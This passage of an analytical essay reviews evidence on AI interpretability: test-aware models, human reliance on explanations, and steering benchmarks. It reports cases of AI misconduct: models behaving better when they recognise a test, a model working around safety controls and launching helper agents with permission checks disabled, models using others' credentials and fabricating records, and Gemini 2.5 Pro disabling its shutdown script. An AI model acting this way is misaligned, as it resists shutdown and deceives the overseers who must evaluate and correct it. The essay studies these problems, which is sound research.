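London concludes from the pneumonia model and its asthma rule that hospitals should use a model only for the exact decisions they have tested it for, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Nobody had validated that model for deciding who could safely go without standard care. This answers the usual reading of the case well, but it still depends on someone noticing that predicting deaths and allocating care are different tasks.

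The comparison with medicine also implies a high standard of testing. London wants developers to try models on several data sets, compare them with standard care in prospective trials and keep auditing them in use. Testing on a few hundred held-out records falls well short of that. A 2025 review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation.

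### Models that recognise a test

Aspirin works the same way in a clinical trial as it does at home, but some AI systems in 2026 behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. I think this is the most serious difficulty for Shen's argument. It arises mainly with language models and with agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. These systems can often detect that they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

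Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, its report on the model's capabilities and risks, describes rates of evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized". People who read only what the model writes will therefore miss some of it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The British government's AI Security Institute lists evaluation awareness as an important limitation of its work.

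Shen's formal framework can accommodate this. An agent is still a function if everything it has read counts as input, and tests and real tasks are then two populations of inputs. But this gap is much worse than leaving out the self-employed. Testers can fix an ordinary gap by collecting more varied cases, whereas a model that recognises tests may behave differently because it is being tested, in which case the tests sample none of its real use.

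As a rough illustration, suppose an agent misbehaves in a share $q$ of real tasks but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, only one in five can reveal misbehaviour, so the failure rate in testing is $0.2q$. If all 300 tests are clean, $0.2q$ is below about 1% and $q$ could be as high as 5%. If the agent recognises 99% of tests, $q$ could be as high as 99%, and the tests have established almost nothing. Even these limits assume that the most revealing tests are no easier to recognise than the others.

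### How much recognition changes behaviour

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

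A larger comparison by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published in November 2026, found a gap in the opposite direction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that they ran six models on a test of whether agents respect warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Statements that they were being evaluated appeared in the models' written reasoning in 57.0–83.7% of test cases, against 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

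The model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered most. It succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when it took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

Other results are mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, found that one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Overall, though, the benchmark found no systematic effect of such suspicion on outcomes. In one episode the model considered that refusing might be the correct response to the test, but reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and went ahead with a hazardous pour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026)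 cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' stated awareness of being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

It is well established that models recognise tests, but the effect on their behaviour varies in size and direction, so testers cannot apply a standard correction. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, says that safety benchmarks rest on a "silent assumption" that behaviour in tests reliably predicts behaviour in deployment.

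A model can behave differently under test without having moral agency, which Shen denies it has, or even aims of its own. Its behaviour only has to depend on what it infers the tester wants. The bank's loan model doesn't have this problem, because it receives 23 numbers and a test application can be identical to a real one. Shen's argument holds up well for such a model as long as the bank samples the right applicants. For agents, the argument also needs the premise that they behave the same way in tests as in use, which testers currently can't take for granted.

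### Watching real use, or looking inside

Someone who agrees with Shen could reply that people should observe models at work as well as in tests. This is still behavioural evidence, and it samples the contract population directly. Hsu and Arnesen found their gap this way, without examining any model's internals. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits. According to Infobae, the audits found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. OpenAI also simulates deployment from real conversations, but a model may still notice something wrong if the simulated tools reply inconsistently.

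Monitoring can catch problems too rare for most tests to find. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use found the model working around safety controls, or launching helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it covered. At that rate, 300 tests would have at most a 3% chance of showing even one case. But monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened, so it doesn't help when even one failure would be unacceptable.

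The other option is to look inside the model to judge how far to trust the tests. Anthropic's card lists analyses of the model's internals under the reliability of its alignment assessment. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how this worked for the later Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of behavioural audits, and a judge scored whether internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. The judge found such a connection in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three other recent models.

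Shen's framework could count this evidence as one more certificate. But Shen regards interpretability as peripheral to trust, and here it affects how much weight the behavioural evidence deserves. The interpretability evidence is also incomplete. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't use the 43% figure to correct the audit's results.

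## What experiments show when people are given explanations

Shen warns that explanations can raise people's trust without good reason, while supporters of interpretability expect explanations to help people judge when to follow a model's output. Researchers can test both claims by giving some people an explanation with the output and others only the output, then comparing what they do. The results so far mostly haven't borne out the supporters' expectation.

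### Trust, reliance, calibration and decisions

These experiments measure at least four outcomes. Reported trust is how people rate the AI on a questionnaire, such as how far they agree that it is reliable. Reliance is how much they follow its advice, for instance how often they drop their first answer when the AI disagrees. People show calibrated trust by following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Decision quality is how often the final decision is correct.

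An explanation can raise reported trust and reliance and still make decisions worse. Suppose a loan officer judges each application before seeing the model's recommendation, and the two disagree on 40 yes-or-no decisions. The model is right on 20 and the officer on the other 20. Without explanations, the officer switches to the model's answer in 10 of the 20 cases where it is right and 5 of the 20 where it is wrong, and so gets 10 + 15 = 25 decisions right. Then the bank adds a fluent explanation to every recommendation. The officer now trusts the model more and switches twice as often, in 15 of the 20 cases where it is right and 15 of the 20 where it is wrong, and so gets only 15 + 5 = 20 decisions right.

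More generally, if the model is right in $a$ of the disagreements and wrong in $b$, the explanation changes the number of correct decisions by

$$a\,\Delta s_{r} - b\,\Delta s_{w}$$

where $\Delta s_{r}$ and $\Delta s_{w}$ are the changes in the officer's switching rate when the model is right and when it is wrong. In the example this is 20 × 0.25 − 20 × 0.5 = −5. If the model had been right in 30 of the 40 disagreements, the same changes would have gained 2.5 correct decisions, even though the officer had stopped distinguishing good recommendations from bad ones. So better decisions don't prove that trust is calibrated either.

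How much people say they trust an AI is a poor guide to how much they rely on it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, had about 300 people imagine working in a university's student support office. Each participant judged whether 15 students would graduate or drop out, with advice from an AI that was wrong about four of them. The correlation between reported trust and agreement with the AI was only 0.25, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that every explanation format it tested raised trust scores, with rules raising the average total from 56.4 to 59.9. Given the weak correlation, a company could not infer from these scores that people would follow the system more, let alone that they should.

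### A formula on the screen

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side using a simple statistical model. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment, and some participants saw its formula while others saw only its output. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions.

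In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it in that sense. They also reported slightly more confidence in its predictions than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. But they didn't follow the predictions any more closely, even though they would have done better on ordinary apartments by accepting them.

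The experiment also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

The effect reappeared in a second experiment, with prices closer to typical American ones. It disappeared in a third, where participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. In the fourth, it essentially disappeared for participants who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers think that the extra numbers overloaded people, who then overlooked how unusual the apartment was.

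The participants were laypeople using one simple kind of model, so the harm may not extend to experts or to other tools. Although the formula hindered people trying to price an apartment, it helped experts looking for a flaw. The researchers designed the odd apartments by reading the formula, noticing the large figure for bathrooms and working out where it would mislead.

### Data scientists who saw what they expected

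Expertise alone does not solve the problem. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a trained model and one of two tools for understanding it. One was SHAP, and the other displayed a generalised additive model (GAM), which is interpretable by design because it adds up a separate curve for each input.

The exercise used census data on incomes and contained six common problems. For instance, the researchers had replaced the age of one in ten high earners with 38, which made the model's predictions spike at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed. One participant saw the spike, could not explain it and decided that it made sense. Another said that SHAP, as a publicly available tool, "must be doing something right". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that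 they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and her co-authors then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for deployment as the others did. Across all the groups, about two-thirds considered it ready. Participants with the GAM read their charts more accurately and with less effort than those with SHAP, and were more sceptical of the model when the names were rearranged.

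Both studies show that experienced people can confidently misread an explanation, and Kaur et al. (2024) cite several studies of practitioners and lay users with similar findings. Everyone in the first two studies used a tool, so their results cannot show that the tools did harm.

### What the pooled results say about explanations

Results from single experiments depend heavily on the task, so *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The paper reports differences in performance as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. For example, if accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points from person to person, a $g$ of −0.23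 means that one average is 2.3 points lower than the other.

People working with an AI did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.64), but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better ($g$ = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference.

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both ($g$ = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse ($g$ = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each task. People classifying bird photographs scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are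 also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, an explanation does little to make up for not knowing the subject.

They suggest that researchers put less emphasis on explanations. That may be premature, because their average combines very different settings. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (September 2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed the same studies according to whether participants were told the correct answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any such feedback.

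| What participants received | Number of results | Performance against the better of human or AI alone ($g$) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Feedback made no clear difference among the results without explanations. Berger and her co-authors conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. A loan officer who learns that the model was wrong about five applicants can check the explanations for what those five had in common.

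The evidence for this is suggestive at best. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that provided it may differ from the rest in other ways, and the interval for the positive result includes zero. The negative figure compares people who had explanations with whichever did better alone, the human or the AI, rather than with people who used the same AI without explanations, so it does not show that explanations made anyone perform worse.

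Lenders also wait a long time to learn whether a loan decision was right, and for applicants they refuse, they never learn. A bank could still train its officers on old applications whose outcomes it knows, but the training would need to include the kinds of cases the model gets wrong. Participants in the first apartment experiment saw the true prices of ten apartments during training, but they saw apartments with odd layouts only at the end of the test.

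### Persuasive text and readers in a hurry

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly support the older doubts and suggest that people often barely read explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants judged the same kind of student cases, saw the AI's suggestion and then decided again. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants who were shown that explanation missed the instruction. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the case was the easiest in the set and the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice. But participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases.

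When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong, so they could partly tell the difference. Participants with no experience of AI who read full-text explanations switched 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. The text seems to have persuaded them almost regardless of whether the AI was correct. Participants with AI experience who read the same text distinguished better, switching 51.1% of the time when it was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. These figures come from an exploratory analysis. The version with full-text explanations also ran in a later round and used a different AI than the version without explanations, so the text may not be the only reason for the high rates.

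The 2026 paper by Spillner and colleagues made a cleaner comparison and found that explanations had no significant effect on how often people accepted wrong advice. However, the AI was simulated, and each explanation listed the three facts about a student that best fitted the AI's answer, whether right or wrong, so the explanations could hardly expose a mistake. The two papers also appear to share 146 participants, so they are not independent evidence.

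Making people decide first did not help either, and it significantly increased their acceptance of wrong advice. In the third apartment experiment, the same precaution had coincided with better correction of the model's mistakes, so a company cannot assume a safeguard that worked in one task will work in another.

Language models can produce fluent explanations for almost any answer, so the effect of persuasive text matters more than it did in 2018. There is little evidence about the effect of their explanations in particular. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, describes a neuroradiology study in which detailed rationales from GPT-4 led people to defer to its recommendations even when they were wrong. It also cites an experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. When the AI in that experiment was wrong, participants performed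 best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. GPT-4 is several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their explanations are at least as fluent, so there is little reason to expect the effect to have gone away.

Two reviews reach similar conclusions about older kinds of explanation. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations using rules or examples often increased reliance on wrong predictions. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, warns that explanations can raise trust and also lead people to rely on incorrect information.

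### Where explanations helped

Some explanations change what people do. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the inputs that would have altered the output. For a refused applicant, a single-value explanation might be that a debt of £3,500 would have led to approval, and a range explanation might be that any debt below £4,000 would have. Only the explanations with ranges significantly increased reliance compared with no explanation, and only when participants could see all the information about a case. The experiment is more informative than most because it measured behaviour instead of asking about trust, but greater reliance is an improvement only where the AI is reliable.

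The evidence of benefit is better for telling people when a model is likely to be wrong. The warning about odd apartments improved people's estimates whether or not they could see the formula. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* summarises a study of 72 people by Zhang and colleagues, in which trust rose in line with the AI's stated confidence. That is a step towards calibrated trust if the stated confidence is accurate. The combination of explanations and feedback in the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues may also count as this kind of information.

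In each of these cases, people could check the recommendation against something, such as a fact about the apartment or a record of earlier mistakes. Knowledge of the subject seems to work the same way, which would explain the results with the bird photographs. A list of reasons for an output gives people much less to check it against, especially if the system can produce equally good reasons for a wrong answer.

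### A narrower argument from trust

These experiments support a narrow version of the trust argument, that explanations can help people rely on a model appropriately if they reveal something about when the model fails, and if the people using them have the knowledge, time or feedback to act on it. The experiments contradict the broader version, that explaining a model's outputs leads people to trust it appropriately. The evidence for the narrow version comes more from comparisons between studies than from experiments designed to test it.

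Most of the evidence also comes from settings unlike a bank. Many participants were online workers making imaginary decisions, and they might read more carefully if their jobs depended on the result. Experiments with practitioners are rare. Only two of the 161 empirical studies reviewed in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) ran controlled experiments. A bank that wants to claim its explanations produce calibrated trust would have to test them on its own loan officers, with enough cases where the model is wrong. It would also have to report how often the officers follow the model when it is right and when it is wrong.

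The experiments do little to weaken other arguments for interpretability. An applicant who is refused a loan needs to know the reasons in order to challenge the decision, whether or not those reasons would make a loan officer more accurate. Engineers and auditors look for flaws in a model, which is a different task from deciding whether to accept its recommendation. The apartment researchers found their model's weakness by reading its formula, but the data scientists in the census exercise had tools for the same purpose and missed most of the problems, so access to a model's workings does not guarantee that experts will find its flaws.

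## Why much interpretability research does not reach practice

The data scientists in the census exercise missed most of the planted problems, but they were at least using interpretability tools. Most published methods are probably never used by practitioners at all. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) argues that explanations rarely influence real workflows and that people often generate them and then discard them. Critics who say that the research "stays theoretical" are probably right that few people outside research use the results, although hardly anyone has measured use directly. The criticism can also mean that researchers write too much formal theory, but the evidence is against that.

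### What 617 papers set out to do

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, mostly from 2023 and 2024. They searched abstracts for words like "explainable" and "interpretability", then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to select the papers whose main stated topic was how to explain machine-learning models, which left 617. The model then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper's claims. As a check, the researchers asked the same questions about smaller sets of 2025 papers from CVPR, a computer-vision conference, and ACL, a language-processing conference.

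| The paper claims to | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR | CVPR 2025 | ACL 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Propose a new method as its main contribution | 77% | 77% | 66% |
| Be mainly about mathematical theory | 20% | 4% | 2% |
| Define interpretability or explainability formally | 11% | 0% | 4% |
| Include a study with human users | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Test the faithfulness of explanations | 56% | 62% | 55% |
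| Demonstrate a concrete downstream impact | 76% | 85% | 86% |

Only a fifth of the papers from the three main conferences were mostly theoretical, and the theory usually dealt with side issues. Nearly four in five papers offered a new method, but only about one in nine formally defined what an explanation should achieve. A bank's engineers reading these papers would find many ways to compute which inputs "mattered" to a refusal, but few definitions of "mattered" that they could check.

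Moshkovitz and colleagues want more theory that would make methods testable. They praise counterfactual explanations for having a precise goal. LIME's goal is less clear. Its explanations depend on how large a neighbourhood of similar cases the user chooses, and nobody has specified what aspect of the explanation that choice should control.

The percentages are less precise than they look. The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22, or 88%. With so few checks, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 97%. The checks were also spread over 20 questions, so they provide almost no evidence about the model's accuracy on any one question. Errors matter most for the small percentages. If the model wrongly credited 5% of the papers that had no user study with having one, the true share of papers with a user study would be about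 6% instead of 11%. Errors of that size would make little difference to the 77% for new methods.

The averages also give six conference editions equal weight regardless of size, and one of the six is ICLR 2025. From the third question on, the CVPR percentages are all multiples of 1/26, so they may be based on fewer than the 79 papers in that sample. Half of the papers in the main survey claimed to study models that are interpretable by construction, while the paper's criticism is mainly of post-hoc methods.

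### Claims of impact

Although 76% of the papers claim a concrete downstream impact, the research may still go unused in practice. The language model was asked whether a paper claimed to show such an impact "via experiments", and the examples in the question included debugging a model and identifying spurious correlations. Researchers could meet that standard with laboratory experiments alone. For example, they could train a credit model on the FICO data, plant a false pattern in it and show that a new method finds the pattern. Their paper could get a "yes" even if no lender ever tried the method.

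The survey also recorded authors' claims about their work without judging whether they were true, and authors have an incentive to claim that their work is useful. Only 11% of papers included a user study, so at least 65% claimed a practical impact without one. Some of those claims will be sound, because a method that automatically removes mislabelled training data doesn't need a user study. But showing that a method helps people find faults requires one, as the census exercise showed.

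*Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026), a blog post about the project, gives more direct evidence. Srinivas, who co-wrote the paper, helped organise a 2023 NeurIPS workshop specifically for applications of explainable AI. Few application papers arrived, though he fondly remembers one on improving the manufacture of solar cells. The group then wondered whether the useful work was happening unseen in companies, and asked 34 researchers and practitioners, most of whom found explanations at least moderately helpful. The tools therefore have users, but Srinivas still isn't sure whether they let anyone do something new that would be hard otherwise.

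### Rewards for novelty and no clear measure of success

Orgad and colleagues blame incentives for much of the gap between research and practice. Conferences accept papers on new methods without requiring a demonstrated application, while reviewers may dismiss applied work as "merely engineering". A researcher who spends a year helping a bank adopt an existing method may therefore have less to publish than one who spends three months inventing a slightly different method.

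Rewards for novelty cannot be the whole explanation because, as they acknowledge, the rest of machine learning rewards novelty too. But a new image classifier has to beat earlier ones on an established benchmark, whereas interpretability researchers have not agreed on what would count as success. Moshkovitz and colleagues use the same contrast to answer the objection that deep learning also produced its methods before its theory. In deep learning, researchers could use predictive accuracy to decide which methods to keep.

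Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, written by Nanda's team in late 2025, describes research done without a measure of practical usefulness. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged by how accurately they reproduced a network's internal activity while keeping few components active at once. The scores improved, but nobody knew how a given error would affect practical use. The team had also predicted that detectors built from these components would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but tests showed this was mostly false. The team then cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, though it still considers them good for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

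Orgad and colleagues also point to the settings researchers choose. Many studies of language models examine how a small model predicts a single next word, while people use language models to write long answers, so the findings may not carry over. Simple settings are still useful as controlled tests, and the objection is weaker for a bank, whose credit model may be no bigger than those studied.

Their most practical complaint, which they call "grading on a curve", is that researchers compare interpretability methods mainly with each other. If a new attribution method beats SHAP on a faithfulness test, the bank still doesn't know whether the method would find a flaw in the loan model faster than an engineer who changes one input at a time and reruns the model.

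These are arguments in a position paper, and nobody has measured how much each cause contributes. Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. One reviewer's doubt is weak evidence against a paper, but these papers were submitted to a workshop on this theme, so the share in the field at large is probably higher. The position paper also lists obstacles to deployment, such as the expertise the tools require.

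### What citations show

Interpretability research seems to have some influence on other researchers. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam et al., 2024) examines a network of 185,384 papers, which includes all papers published at two language-processing conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023, the papers they cited, and the papers that cited them. Most citations of interpretability and analysis papers came from outside that subfield. A random interpretability and analysis paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random paper on machine translation.

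Orgad and colleagues cite this study as evidence that interpretability's influence is mostly conceptual, and part of the study supports this claim. Other researchers most often cited the influential interpretability papers as background. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside the subfield, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability work, according to automatic labels from the search engine Semantic Scholar.

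But Mosbach and colleagues are more optimistic than that summary suggests. They read the titles and abstracts of 456 papers strongly influenced by the ten most-cited interpretability papers. More than a third of the papers from outside interpretability proposed new methods, such as ways to reduce bias or choose examples for a prompt. Mosbach and colleagues present this as a counterexample to the claim that interpretability never improves models.

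They also surveyed 138 people in language processing, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Of those outsiders, 60% said interpretability research had given them ideas for their own research. Most respondents thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without it, but not impossible. People in the subfield rated its contribution lower than outsiders did, perhaps because they had read typical papers as well as the famous ones. 72% of respondents called interpretability very important for work on bias, while 31% called it unimportant for engineering large language models.

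The study defines interpretability very broadly, as Potts does, so it credits the field with some work that never looks inside a model. The bias-reduction methods, for example, cite data sets for measuring stereotypes. More importantly, the study covers how research influences other research. Only one of the 138 survey respondents was an industry practitioner who did not do research, so the survey can't show whether anything reached a product.

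### AxBench and the comparison with prompting

Orgad and colleagues want interpretability methods to be tested against ordinary alternatives, as one benchmark for steering language models does. Steering a model means pushing its output in a chosen direction, for example by making it mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer. People usually do this by prompting (adding an instruction to the model's input) or fine-tuning (training the model further on examples). Interpretability researchers hoped to do it by finding a concept in the model's internal activity and amplifying it.

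*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches on two versions of Gemma-2, a family of small open models from Google, with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The 500 concepts it used came from the labels of an existing set of sparse autoencoders. For each concept, the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included it, and the researchers added 72 ordinary answers from the Gemma model. Most of the trained methods learned from these examples, but the sparse autoencoders had already been trained.

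Each method then steered the model on ten everyday instructions. The researchers used five of them to choose the strength of the intervention and the other five to score the result. GPT-4o-mini gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and being fluent ($f$), and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

The overall score is 0 if any of its three component scores is 0. A fluent answer full of bridges that ignores the question scores 0, and one that half answers it scores 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5), or 1.5. This penalty matters because amplifying a concept more strongly makes the model worse at following instructions.

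A separate test measured how well each method detects the concept in a text. A method's score is the chance that it ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | How it works | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Gives a language model instructions in words | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small adjustment to the internal activity | 0.741 | not tested |
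| LoRA | Trains a small set of added weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction in the internal activity for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activity without the concept from average activity with it | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Uses the component whose label names the concept | 0.165 | 0.695 |

Prompting steered the models best, and it scored much higher on the larger model (about 1.07) than on the smaller one (about 0.71). The sparse autoencoders scored poorly on both. Newer models follow instructions far better than Gemma-2, so prompting's advantage on requests like these has probably grown.

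Detection went better for methods that use internal activity. Subtracting two averages did slightly better than asking a language model. But counting the words in each text scored 0.914, so the task was not very hard, and the sparse autoencoders scored far lower. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose a better component, detection rose to 0.917 but steering did not improve. They attribute part of the poor result to the automatically written labels, which often describe particular words instead of broader ideas.

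The results are worse for sparse autoencoders than for interpretability as a whole. The benchmark includes LoReFT as an ordinary fine-tuning baseline, but Orgad and colleagues say that interpretability findings inspired the approach behind it. The test also suits prompting unusually well, because a prompt can directly ask the model to discuss a given topic, such as a bridge.

Asking a model about its behaviour helps less when the model recognises tests. Google DeepMind reports that Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misbehaviour until researchers steered the model away from test awareness. They did this by subtracting the difference in internal activity between two contrasting prompts, and the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. In principle, the subtraction itself could have caused some of the misbehaviour, though Nanda's team doubts that it did.

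### Later results on the same benchmark

Some of the 2025 rankings depended on how the researchers set up each method. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved the setup for sparse autoencoders by making their own labels for the components. They ran posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange through a Gemma-2 model and matched each component to the user-assigned tag of the posts where it was active. They kept the 50 best matches from each forum and chose a separate steering strength for each. On several forums, the components then steered about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but less well than prompting.

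This shows that the original labels were a large part of the problem. But the comparison with LoRA favors Jørgensen and Hansen's method, because they tested concepts for which they had already found a good component, while the benchmark drew its concepts from a general list. They don't recommend the technique for products either, and describe steering with these components as "controlled damage" to the model. They consider it useful in research, where it can confirm that a component has the effect its label implies.

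Fine-tuning results also depend on how the method is tuned. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a LoRA score of 0.914 on the 500 concepts with the smaller Gemma-2 model, where the 2025 benchmark had found about 0.64. The set-ups differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the new score is higher than prompting's 2025 score on the same model. A company choosing between prompting and fine-tuning shouldn't rely on the 2025 ranking.

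The benchmark also lets a method use a different strength for each concept, which would be awkward in a product that has to handle unexpected requests. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) criticizes earlier steering benchmarks for this and tests methods at one fixed setting, including under stress. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) adds that the original tests covered only English.

### What MIB measures

A second benchmark, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), tests whether methods find the right parts of a network. It uses four tasks on five language models and has two tracks.

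In the circuit track, a method must find the components and connections that matter most for a task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, explains that the score combines faithfulness across circuits of different sizes. A good method needs only a small part of the network to reproduce what the whole network does. The best-performing methods estimated each component's contribution to the output or learned which components to switch off.

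The other track tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular piece of information. For the loan model, this might be whether the applicant has missed a payment. Researchers would change the activity thought to carry this fact and see whether the score changes as if the applicant's record had changed. Distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to look for the right pattern of activity, did best. Components from sparse autoencoders did no better than the network's raw units.

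Mueller and colleagues say the results make them more confident that the field has made real progress, and the competition later in 2025 produced further improvements on both tracks. Interpretability researchers therefore now have at least one of the success signals they lacked. But this benchmark compares interpretability methods only with each other, because prompting cannot locate a circuit. The bank's engineers can use it to learn which method most reliably finds the relevant part of a network, but not whether finding that part would help them fix the model.

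Sparse autoencoders did poorly on both benchmarks. They fall under concept-based explanations, the most common topic in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, with 31% of the papers. Researchers had put a great deal of work into sparse autoencoders before anyone systematically compared them with simpler techniques.

### Bau's case for curiosity

Based on this experience, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind now advises researchers to choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. Researchers can still explore out of curiosity, but the team suggests checking after about two weeks whether the work has led to a testable result.

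In one case, the simplest method was enough, and the team did not have to examine the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction had priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

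Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, replies with a story about Venetian glass. By 1600, the glassmakers of Murano were grinding lenses for spectacles. In 1609 Galileo used Murano glass to build a better telescope and impressed the Venetian senators by showing them distant ships. Then he pointed it at the sky, where there was nothing of practical use to see, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity, because it is the first example of intelligence besides our own that people can take apart. He therefore argues that researchers should ask what thinking and meaning are, even if the answers have no use yet.

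Galileo's story shows that curiosity can lead to major discoveries, but not how often it does, because people who looked through telescopes and found nothing are mostly forgotten. A reader also objected that Galileo's curiosity was not idle, because he hoped to inform the great scientific debates of his time. Bau agreed and revised the text. His position is now closer to the one he was criticising, which also holds that curiosity should start from an important question.

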